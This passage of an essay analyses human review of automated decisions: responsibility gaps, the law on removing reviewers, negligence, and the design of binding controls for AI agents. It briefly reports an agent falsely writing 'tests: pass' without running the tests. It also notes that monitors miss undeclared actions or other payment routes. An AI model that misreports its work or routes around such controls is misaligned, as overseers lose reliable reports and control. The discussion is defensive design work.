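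The control could also stop a payment that the company has good reason to make, such as one to the flooded supplier that needs its money in a different account. The company can still track that reason if the control sends the case to someone who can consider it. The company could also limit the kinds of case that the system receives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that cannot safely handle cyclists. Similarly, the company could automatically pay only suppliers whose bank details have not changed for a year.

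Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that other people may legitimately hold those effects against her. She does not have to be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink beforehand.

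The same person has to pass both tests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that military commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The invoice company could have the same problem. The provider's engineers know that the control only compares a number with a record, and assume that the company verifies changes to the record. The finance director knows that she answers for payments, but believes that the control confirms who owns each account. Nobody meets the tracing condition, although the director would meet it after half an hour's explanation. In the fraud described earlier, by contrast, the operations manager had already been warned of the danger when he switched off the payments team's alerts, so the loss traces back to him.

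On this account, whether the clerk stays does not by itself determine whether there is meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that a person must approve each action, and they deny that somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in control. Meeting their two conditions does not guarantee good results, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war can satisfy both. People can also disagree about which reasons a system should track. A finance director who cares most about fraud could judge the same control differently from one who cares most about paying small suppliers on time.

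### The moral crumple zone

The "moral crumple zone" mentioned earlier is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper, M.C. Elish pointed out that the moral version protects the technology instead. A faulty system can stay in use because people blame its accidents on human error.

The Uber crash in Arizona shows how little a person supervising an automated system may be able to do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, recount that the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact, roughly a human reaction time. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and was not blameless. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci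 point out that Uber had chosen to test unfinished technology on public roads, and that Arizona's authorities had allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies. They think Uber and the authorities both bear some moral responsibility for the death and owe the public an explanation.

Suppose that after a large loss the invoice company brings the clerk back to sign all 2,000 payments a day, with no more time than before. When another payment goes astray, the investigators find her signature on it. Porter and colleagues hold that people deserve blame only if they could have acted otherwise, and the clerk hardly could have. But she appears to have failed because she had the authority to refuse. The investigation may then end with her, and whoever set her workload has little reason to change it.

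Even a weak reviewer may be worth keeping, because she might occasionally notice a problem and having to sign gives her a reason to complain about her workload. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a "meta-task responsibility" to check whether a system allows you to do what you ought to do. A pilot, for example, should find out before take-off whether he will be able to override the collision-avoidance system. Similarly, a clerk who knows that she cannot check the payments and says nothing may bear some responsibility. But holding her responsible is fair only if she can find out what the system does and has somebody to tell, and designers have a duty to make it possible for her to find out.

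Removing a powerless reviewer may therefore make responsibility clearer, as long as the company makes someone with more power responsible for the payments. If it names nobody, people who could have prevented the harm may escape blame.

### The responsibility vacuum

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe a similar problem in software development. AI agents write changes to a program, automated tests check them, and a person approves each change before it takes effect. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that when there are too many changes, nobody can be responsible for them.

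They define responsibility in terms of authority and capacity. An entity has authority over a decision if it has the formal right to put it into effect and the organisation recognises it as the decision-maker. It has capacity if, in the time available, it can work out what the decision rests on and how it might fail, well enough to justify taking responsibility for it. This takes time, attention and access to the original material, such as the code itself. For a decision D and any entity E:

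Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

A responsibility vacuum exists if a decision takes effect and nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it.

Let G be the rate at which decisions arrive for approval and H the rate at which a person can properly verify them. If a clerk needs three minutes to check a payment, H is 20 an hour. If 2,000 payments arrive in an eight-hour day, G is 250 an hour, 12.5 times H. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once G exceeds some multiple of H, the time for each decision falls below the minimum needed to understand it, and approval becomes a ritual. They do not estimate this multiple. They also assume that each decision needs its own sign-off, that the organisation values speed over depth, and that nobody is responsible for decisions as a batch.

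The paper calls the change a "phase transition" and says that verification cannot partly survive it. This is doubtful, because the clerk could check 160 payments a day properly and sign the other 1,840 unread, leaving a vacuum for most payments but not all. Some organisations could also avoid the problem. AI agents can produce code at an almost unlimited rate, but the number of invoices depends on how much the company buys. The company has a vacuum because it does not want to pay for the 13 clerks who could check them all.

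Their account of what happens after a failure is more convincing. The reviewer says she relied on the tests, but some of them only recorded what the agent had reported about its own work. In one of their examples, the software accepts any output that contains the words "tests: pass", which an agent can write without running a test. The invoice control would have the same fault if it accepted the AI system's statement that two account numbers match instead of comparing the numbers itself.

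### Whether more automated checks widen the vacuum

When something goes wrong, software teams often add more automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this widens the responsibility vacuum. Each test gives the reviewer another green mark, which takes less effort to check than code. If she has no more time than before, she reads less of the code. Eventually the team comes to expect approval based on the marks alone, and her capacity to review falls further. They accept that the tests catch the errors they are designed to catch. Their claim is about whether anybody understands the decision, and they support it with general research on automation rather than an experiment of their own.

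Even when a person approves every decision, the effect of an automated check depends on whether it saves her work. If software compares the account numbers so that the clerk no longer has to, a proper review might take one minute instead of three, and H, the number of payments she can properly review, would rise from 20 to 60 an hour. The check itself would not give her more payments to review, though managers might then choose to give her three times as many.

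A binding control changes the situation more, because its result is a decision and not information for an approver. Suppose it allows 1,900 payments a day and sends 100 to the clerk. Only those 100 now need her approval, and she has the authority to decide them and enough time to review 160.

Nobody looks at the other 1,900 individually. Under the formula above, each still leaves a vacuum, because the finance director has authority over a payment that she never sees and so cannot understand. Romanchuk and Bondar offer three options. An organisation can limit the number of decisions to what people can verify, make somebody responsible for a batch or a whole system, or give the software authority to act and treat the results as the organisation's liability. They say the last option formalises the vacuum without resolving it.

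When a control has an accountable owner, that person is responsible for a whole system. The finance director answers for supplier payments as a class, so she needs to understand the rule, including which payments it stops, which it lets through, how it can fail and how much the company could lose. This might take her a few days a month, and it would take little longer if the number of payments doubled. The claim that more checks widen the vacuum therefore does not apply directly here. A new check changes the rule she owns, and she can study the change before it takes effect.

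The same problem can recur at her level. If she sees only a monthly report that 99.8% of payments passed, she is relying on a green mark just as the reviewer did. If her staff change the rules every day, or if she owns forty such systems, G exceeds H again, with rules in place of payments. To have real capacity, she needs to examine a sample of payments with their invoices, including some that the control allowed. Otherwise the software has the authority in practice, and she is responsible only in name.

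Class ownership also means accepting that some wrong payments that nobody judged will go out. That is tolerable when the company can repay whoever loses money. It is much harder to justify to someone who has lost her benefits, because she can reasonably object that nobody considered her case.

### How the design of a review step affects blame

Chiodo and colleagues use a concept from the theory of computation to classify review steps. An oracle machine is an abstract computer that can pause to put a question to an outside source, the oracle, and then continue with the answer. In their model the human reviewer is the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, not counting the option to stop the machine. This gives three kinds of arrangement:

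- **Trivial monitoring:** The machine asks no real queries, so the person can only let it finish or stop it. A clerk who approves or rejects each payment is doing this. The machine computes what mathematicians call a total function, which does not depend on her.
- **Endpoint action:** The machine asks one real query and her answer is the output, as when the clerk chooses which of three orders an invoice belongs to. This corresponds to a many-one reduction.
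- **Involved interaction:** The machine can ask any number of real queries and use each answer in its further work. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, which allows the person the most influence.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction where the stakes are high, because a person who takes part throughout can notice problems early. But her answers affect what the machine does next, and the machine's questions affect how she sees the case, so it becomes hard to tell which of them caused an error. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable. In simpler arrangements, the person's actions are easy to see, which makes it tempting to blame her even if she had little information or power. They are wary, in any arrangement, of holding the reviewer solely liable unless she was malicious or seriously negligent.

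The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, which involved an alarm system but no AI, shows how looking only at the last human action can mislead us about who is responsible. The alarm alerted an employee to a fire but didn't give its exact location. He was on his third day in the job and working unsupervised. A guard had to confirm the fire by climbing to the attic, which would have taken six minutes, but he went to the attic of the wrong building. More than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade. The guard made a mistake, but other people had designed a procedure in which one such mistake could cause a long delay.

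The classification measures how a person can affect the output, not how much good she does. Under it, a clerk who stops a fraudulent payment is doing "trivial monitoring", although Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the power to stop a process can be crucial for safety. Their trade-off also seems less strict than they suggest. More queries mean more possible paths, but a company that logs every answer can rerun a case with one answer changed, provided the software behaves predictably. If several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues hold, fair blame does not require working out each person's exact share.

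The design of the question may matter more than the number of questions. If the control only prompts the clerk to approve or reject a payment, she has to guess what could be wrong. If it shows her that the account number has changed, displays the supplier's old phone number and prompts her to record whether the supplier confirms the change, she can check. It is then much fairer to blame her if she answers yes without phoning.

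### Performing a task and answering for it

The control now compares the account numbers instead of the clerk, but writers disagree about whether responsibility has also passed from people to the control. If software cannot have duties, as Porter and colleagues hold, a person or an organisation still has the duty to ensure that the numbers are compared. Matthias attributes some errors to the learning machine itself but does not think it can answer for them, so on his view people can lose responsibility without anything else acquiring it. Tigard leaves more room for including technology in the practice of holding others responsible, but even if he is right, the control cannot repay the supplier or explain itself to the board.

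A person can also accept responsibility that would not otherwise be hers. Nyholm and Lang, writing with a colleague about opaque AI in healthcare, argue that people involved with a system should voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for harm they are not strictly to blame for. A finance director who agrees to own supplier payments does something similar. The supplier then has somebody to turn to, and she has a reason to inspect the control. But she also needs the power to change the rule or switch it off, and enough time to understand it. Otherwise, she would be in much the same position as the clerk who signed 2,000 payments a day.

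## Who answers in law when no person reviews the decision

The finance director can volunteer to answer for supplier payments, but the law may hold her or the company responsible whether or not she does. An organisation that removes a reviewer faces three legal questions: whether it may do so, who must then provide oversight, and who pays if a decision does harm. Different laws govern each question, so an organisation may be allowed to remove its reviewer and still have to pay for harm that results.

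Most laws on removing a reviewer protect individuals, and few apply to payments between companies. Suppose the invoice company also uses an AI system to score job applicants. A recruiter used to read each application alongside its score and decide whom to reject. Now the software rejects low scorers by itself.

### Whether the company may remove the reviewer

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so such decisions are forbidden by default, even if the person has never objected. They are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on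 contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The standard for "necessary" is strict here. EU data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with an exceptionally large number of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. Saving a recruiter's salary would probably not meet the standard.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by keeping a person somewhere in the process. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score for the likelihood of repayment. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have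 had no duty to explain the refusal, because the bank had made that decision, and the bank could not have explained how the score was calculated.

The court did not define how heavily a decision must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time, so the ruling may not cover scores that reviewers often disregard. But if the invoice company's recruiter used to reject nearly everyone with a low score, Article 22 may have covered those decisions all along, even though she signed them. A provider that calculates such scores for its customers could also be making automated decisions itself.

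Courts in Amsterdam have considered how much a human reviewer must do for a review to count in law. Uber had blocked drivers from its app for suspected fraud and said that specialist employees had made the decisions. The district court accepted this in 2021, but the court of appeal rejected it in April 2023. Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had or that they had spoken to the drivers, and the appeal court concluded that their part was little more than symbolic. A court can therefore treat a nominal review as no review, and a company that carried out a real review but kept poor records of it may also lose.

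The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, British companies have generally been free to make significant decisions without a reviewer if they inform the people affected, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision is solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. In some professions, separate licensing laws require a person's judgement, although a US state can suspend such a requirement, as Utah did for some prescription renewals.

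### Colorado's presumption about scores

Colorado also lets a company remove the reviewer. The state enacted SB 26-189 in May 2026, and its duties start on 1 January 2027. The law covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and some other services. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a deployer's main duties are to give notice that it uses the technology, explain the technology's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and let the affected person request meaningful human review.

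According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, the reviewer needs training, the authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the system's output. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence and must not default to that output. The company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

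A person who reviews a decision on request does not replace the earlier reviewer, who could have stopped the decision before it took effect. By the time a rejected applicant asks for a second look, the company may have hired someone else. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes an August draft of the state's rules that tried to address this by having companies suspend the adverse outcome during the review when possible. A review on request also helps only those who ask, and most recipients in the Robodebt trials never made contact.

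Many companies will keep a recruiter and say that she, not the software, made the decision. Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that make this harder to prove. The rules, as quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), presume that the technology materially influenced the outcome if it gives a person a rank, score, classification or recommendation and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision.

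In the rules' example, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the scores. The employer can rebut it with evidence that she independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. It can also point to a decision that went against the score. But if she hired the top candidate on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

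The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had objected to an October draft in which the presumption depended partly on whether the outcome matched the software's output. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argued that this confused correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection is fair, and the adopted text only partly meets it. Agreement no longer seems to trigger the presumption, but a reviewer who rightly agrees with an accurate system still produces less evidence in her employer's favour than one who overrules it. An employer could probably avoid the presumption by hiding the scores from the reviewer until she has decided, but the scores would then be of little use to it.

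The presumption applies only to whether the law covers the technology, not to whether the employer discriminated. The adopted rules are not yet final, and a federal court has suspended enforcement while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenges the law. The suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that companies will not face penalties or investigation for alleged violations up to that day.

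California's new rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only when software makes a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A company with such a reviewer is outside California's rules, but Colorado's may still cover it, because a score can influence a decision that a person makes. A California company without such a reviewer must generally offer people either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

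### Whether a binding control counts as human involvement

Suppose the invoice company puts a binding control between its AI system and the applicants. If the system rejects someone for lacking a qualification that appears in their application, the control stops the rejection and sends the case to a recruiter. People wrote this rule, and it will prevent some bad decisions. But when the control lets a rejection through, it probably cannot count as human involvement, because the tests above require a person to consider the particular applicant and nobody has done so. No court appears to have decided the point.

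The recruiter's involvement can count in the cases that reach her if she has the time and authority to judge them. The company could therefore use the control to decide where it needs a person. If it sent every proposed rejection to a recruiter and automated only favourable decisions, few people would have grounds to complain that they had been rejected automatically.

This works less well if the company has only a few places to offer, because choosing some applicants means rejecting the rest. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) included an example in which software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The employer owed notices to the other 77, although the software had only selected the 10.

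A fixed rule can also matter because the rule, rather than the AI system, may determine the decision. If a company rejects every applicant for a driving job who has no licence, the AI system's score makes no difference to those applicants. Under Colorado's October draft, a consistently applied cut-off of this kind was grounds for rebutting the presumption. Crenshaw wanted the state to go further and exempt all tools that apply if-then rules set in advance by people, because such tools have no discretion.

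California takes nearly the opposite approach. According to National Law Review, the state's definition can include basic rule-based technologies, even spreadsheets, if they replace human decision-making. Robodebt is a good reason to prefer this approach, because a fixed rule did the damage there. A fixed rule is easier to explain and challenge than a learned score, but exempting fixed rules would remove protection from people harmed by a bad one. Colorado's August draft would at least have required companies to tell them about any automatic-denial factor, such as a credit score of 580.

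### Who must supply oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of products such as machinery and medical devices, and systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, among them hiring, credit and education. Annex III covers the invoice company's scoring of applicants but not its supplier payments. The European Commission once estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. The Act divides oversight between two organisations, mainly through Articles 14 and 26.

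| Part of oversight | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| People | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
| Understanding | Enable those people to understand the system's capacities and limits | Use the system according to the provider's instructions |
| Over-reliance | Enable them to remain aware that they may trust the output too much | No specific matching duty |
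| Intervention | Make it possible to disregard or override an output and to stop the system | Monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it presents a risk |
| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, and that mere presence is not enough. A company could drop the recruiter's check of each application and still comply if trained staff monitored the system and could intervene in time. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. In most such cases, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

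Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division does not fit the problem of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. The bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, and its causes include the overseer's motivation and working conditions as well as the design of the screen. But the specific duty concerning it falls on the provider, who does not set the recruiter's targets or decide how many applications she handles. The provider can comply by making her aware of the bias, even though her employer gives her 14 seconds for each decision.

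The deployer's general duty to provide competent staff and give them authority and support fills part of this gap. A regulator could argue that a reviewer with only 14 seconds lacks the necessary support. But to prove that automation bias caused a particular error, the regulator would need to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

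Bauer also argues that a regulator can observe that a company assigned someone to oversight and trained her, but not whether she would catch an error. He cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, the date is now 2 August 2028. Until the Annex III duties apply, an employer in the EU that removes its recruiter does not have to assign people to oversee the system under Article 26, but it still has to satisfy the GDPR.

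A binding control can meet part of the provider's duty. The Act allows for oversight measures that the provider builds into the system and others that it identifies for the deployer to carry out, and a control that pauses doubtful cases could be either. It cannot meet the deployer's duty to assign people to oversight, because Article 26 requires natural persons.

It is less clear how few people would be enough. One trained employee who could stop a system that handles 50,000 applications might satisfy the wording of the Act without providing effective oversight. A good control could make her oversight more credible by sending her only the cases that need judgement. No court has ruled on this, or on whether a deployer that adds its own control to a bought system has modified it enough to take on the provider's duties. The deployer seems unlikely to take on those duties if the control only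 blocks or pauses outputs, but more likely to if the control changes what the system is for.

Apart from these laws, many sectors, such as securities trading and driverless vehicles, have their own rules about who supervises automated systems. Where no such rule exists, a company may have no specific duty to provide oversight, and it may learn what it should have done only when somebody sues.

### Negligence and the cost of a precaution

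A fine goes to the state, so a person who has been harmed usually has to bring her own claim, often under law much older than AI. If she has a contract with the company, this may be simple, as it is for the unpaid supplier. Otherwise, she will often have to show negligence.

Negligence, the careless breach of a duty owed to someone else, is clearest in cases of physical injury, because courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. In an invented example, a haulage company uses an AI system to plan how to load its lorries and has removed the foreman who used to check the weights. An overloaded lorry then fails to stop and injures another driver. The company plainly owes other road users a duty of care, so the dispute will be about whether it was careless.

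American courts sometimes weigh a precaution with a formula that the judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. If B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss, leaving it out is careless when:

B < P × L

Suppose the haulage company has a 6% chance each year of a serious crash caused by overloading, with an average loss of $2 million. A binding control that stops overloaded lorries from leaving costs $20,000 a year and reduces the chance to 1%. It prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000 a year, so going without it is careless. Keeping the foreman as well would reduce the chance from 1% to 0.5%, which prevents another $10,000 of expected loss a year. That is less than the $60,000 a year the foreman would cost, so on these figures the company does not need the foreman.

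Real companies seldom know such numbers, and courts use the formula as a guide rather than a required calculation. But the formula shows why a binding control can be evidence of reasonable care, and why the strength of that evidence depends on what the control checks. For example, a control that measures a load's weight does not help a company defend against a claim that the load was badly secured.

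A company cannot rely on the fact that other companies have also removed their human reviewers. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, tugboat owners argued that most of their industry did not provide radios for receiving weather reports. Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can lag behind in adopting a sensible precaution. The same reasoning could count against a company that has no automated check once good ones are cheap, or one that has dropped human review where it still catches serious errors.

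The control's log may also help the injured driver. If it shows that a manager released forty overloaded lorries in a month, the company can hardly claim it did not foresee the danger. No court appears to have decided whether replacing a reviewer with a binding control meets the standard of reasonable care.

### Liability for work done by others

If the foreman had still been there and had carelessly passed the lorry, the injured driver would have had an easier claim. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and supervised them carefully, so the driver would only have needed to prove that the foreman was negligent.

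Software cannot be negligent, so if it makes the same mistake, there may be no employee whose wrong the company must answer for. The driver must then prove that the company itself was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the system. A company could therefore reduce its liability by automating a job, even if the number of accidents stayed the same. An expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended in 2019 that organisations using autonomous technology in place of human helpers should be liable as they would be for those helpers. The EU has not enacted such a general rule, and no court appears to have extended vicarious liability to an AI system acting without any human fault.

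Some duties can make a company liable even if it took reasonable care itself. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who had suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. It held that the education authority had a non-delegable duty, which means it could pay somebody else to do the work but would remain liable if they did it carelessly. Such duties protect people who are especially dependent on an organisation, such as pupils and patients, and who have no control over how it does its work.

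One condition in *Woodland* was that the contractor had been negligent. If a school replaced its lifeguard with an AI system that failed to notice a drowning child, a court would have to choose between comparing the system with a careful lifeguard and requiring negligence by a person, such as an engineer at the provider. The first approach would protect the child better and fits the purpose of the duty, but no court appears to have chosen between them.

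Whether a binding control can discharge a duty therefore depends on what the duty requires.

| What the duty requires | Example | Whether a binding control can discharge it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking reasonable care | The haulage company's duty to other drivers | Possibly, if a careful company would have relied on it |
| Ensuring that whoever does the work takes care | A school's duty to its pupils | Undecided, but handing the work to a contractor does not end the duty |
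| Providing a person | Human review on request in Colorado | No, and the adopted rules forbid AI assistance in that review |
| Achieving a result | Paying the supplier what the company owes | Only if the supplier is actually paid |

### Whether a company can blame its AI system

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, as stated on a page the chatbot linked to. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot, which came close to arguing that the chatbot was itself responsible. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the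 chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the facts made this case easy to decide. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, Moffatt was a customer, and the airline offered little evidence of what it had done to prevent errors. The ruling does not settle what would happen if a company had tested its chatbot carefully and enforced limits on what it could promise about refunds. Negligence would then be harder to prove, although a court might still hold the company to the chatbot's promise.

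California has barred the same defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took care, that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault, so they are not automatically liable. A haulage company could present its binding control as evidence of care, but could not defend itself by pointing out that the AI system planned the load without human involvement.

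### Claims against the provider

The injured person may have a better claim against the provider. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defective products whether or not they were negligent, and software counts as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must still show a defect, harm and a causal link, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. A product that breaks mandatory safety rules is presumed defective, and this could in time apply to an AI system that nobody can effectively oversee.

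The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, and companies cannot claim under it, so neither the unpaid supplier nor the rejected job applicant would get anything under it. A deployer is not normally liable unless it substantially modified the product. A provider that left out an obvious binding control may have sold a defective system, but a deployer that switched off the control would mostly face claims under national negligence law.

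In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with those claims. It would have let people obtain evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the system's harmful output. A deployer's failure to monitor a system as instructed was one such breach. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and Bauer reports that no successor is under consideration. As a result, a claimant may show that a deployer neglected oversight and still lose because she cannot prove that proper oversight would have prevented the harm.

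Colorado's law sets out how courts should divide fault between provider and deployer when somebody sues for unlawful discrimination, but it creates no new right to sue. According to Finnegan, liability depends on the system's intended use, and a contract cannot make one party cover the other's violations. A large provider therefore cannot use its standard terms to pass the cost of its own violations to the small employers that buy its software.

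### Whether the law should require a reviewer

Legislators who worry about automated decisions often respond by requiring a person to take part. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering exercise that lists what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. Adding a person may instead combine their weaknesses or create new ones, such as a reviewer who stops paying attention because the machine is usually right.

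Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers seldom decide what the person in an automated decision process is for. They take no position on whether to delegate decisions to software, and admit that they generally cannot agree on this themselves. They distinguish nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking the blame and slowing the process down. These roles need different people and different conditions. Correcting errors requires expertise and time, while treating an applicant with respect requires talking to her. A law that requires only "a human" may produce a person who can do neither and is left in the "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

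They propose regulating the whole system of people and machines, drawing on lessons from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They use the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final Act requires human overseers to have competence, authority and support, which answers part of the criticism, but the mismatch Laux and Ruschemeier describe suggests the problem remains.

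There is a case for mandatory review even if people are no more accurate than machines. A reviewer can learn a fact that is not in the record, and a rejected applicant may reasonably want a person to have considered her case. Requiring real review also limits how fast an organisation can act, because review is slow and expensive. Some companies dislike this, but it is an advantage, at least for decisions that can ruin somebody. If the law had required officers to check every file, Robodebt could not have operated on the scale it did.

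This argument is weak for supplier payments, where delay does harm, and much stronger for benefits and jobs. Even there, a requirement's value depends on how authorities test compliance. The Amsterdam appeal ruling and Colorado's presumption are improvements because they make companies produce evidence of what the reviewer did. But this evidence covers the reviewer's time, authority and expertise, and the material she looked at. None of these tests of human involvement depends on how many errors she catches, so a company could pass with a reviewer who misses most of them and fail with a binding control that stops more.

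## How a binding control allows, refuses or escalates an action

So far, the invoice company's binding control has only compared account numbers. It needs more rules and facts to take over more of the clerk's work, but it handles every payment in the same sequence.

### From proposal to payment

The sequence starts with an exact proposal. "Pay the stationery supplier what we owe" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify the amount or the account. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires every detail that affects the result to have one fixed value before the check begins. If the AI system later changes the amount, the changed version is a new proposal and needs a new check.

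The control intercepts the proposed action and holds it while checking facts from the company's records against written rules. It can also check what the action would lead to. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends an action, works out the state the system would be in afterwards, and blocks the action if that state breaks the policy. For a payment, this could mean calculating how much of a department's budget would be left.

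In pseudocode, the whole sequence might look like this:

```
for each proposed payment p:      (exact supplier, account, amount, invoice)
    hold p
    facts   = the company records that the rules need
    verdict = test p and the facts against the current rules

    if verdict is ALLOWED:
        issue a permit to make payment p once, before a deadline
        if p, the facts and the rules are still the same:
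            use up the permit and send p to the bank
        otherwise:
            cancel the permit and test p again
    if verdict is VIOLATION:
        refuse p and tell the AI system why
    if verdict is UNKNOWN:
        keep holding p and send it to a named person

    log p, the facts, the rule version, the verdict and the result

if any step fails, p stays on hold
```

The permit ensures that the bank receives only the payment that passed the check. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, call it an execution grant. It covers a single action and ends when it is used, expires or is revoked. In each of 100 trials, they had parts of a system make 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, and exactly one attempt succeeded. Without this protection, a program that retries after a network fault could pay a supplier twice.

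The control rechecks the facts just before payment in case they have changed since the verdict, for example because the supplier has cancelled the invoice. A used permit does not prove that the money arrived, so the log must also include the bank's confirmation.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes logging the version of the rule, the verdict, the time and a digest of what the AI system sent or received. A digest is a short code calculated from content, and it no longer matches if anyone alters that content. If the rules always give the same verdict on the same facts, an auditor can rerun the check months later and see whether the result was right.

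### What makes a control binding

Since the 1970s, security engineers have called this kind of component a reference monitor. It must check every relevant action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to analyse. For an AI system that proposes decisions, these requirements lead to four conditions.

The control must cover every way the AI system can carry out the action. If the system can also pay suppliers through the bank's website, a control on the payment software does not bind it. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where all data enters or leaves the agent's isolated environment, because a monitor attached to the agent's tools detects only the actions the agent declares. Another approach is to withhold the bank password from the AI system. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) can add a credential to a web request after allowing the request.

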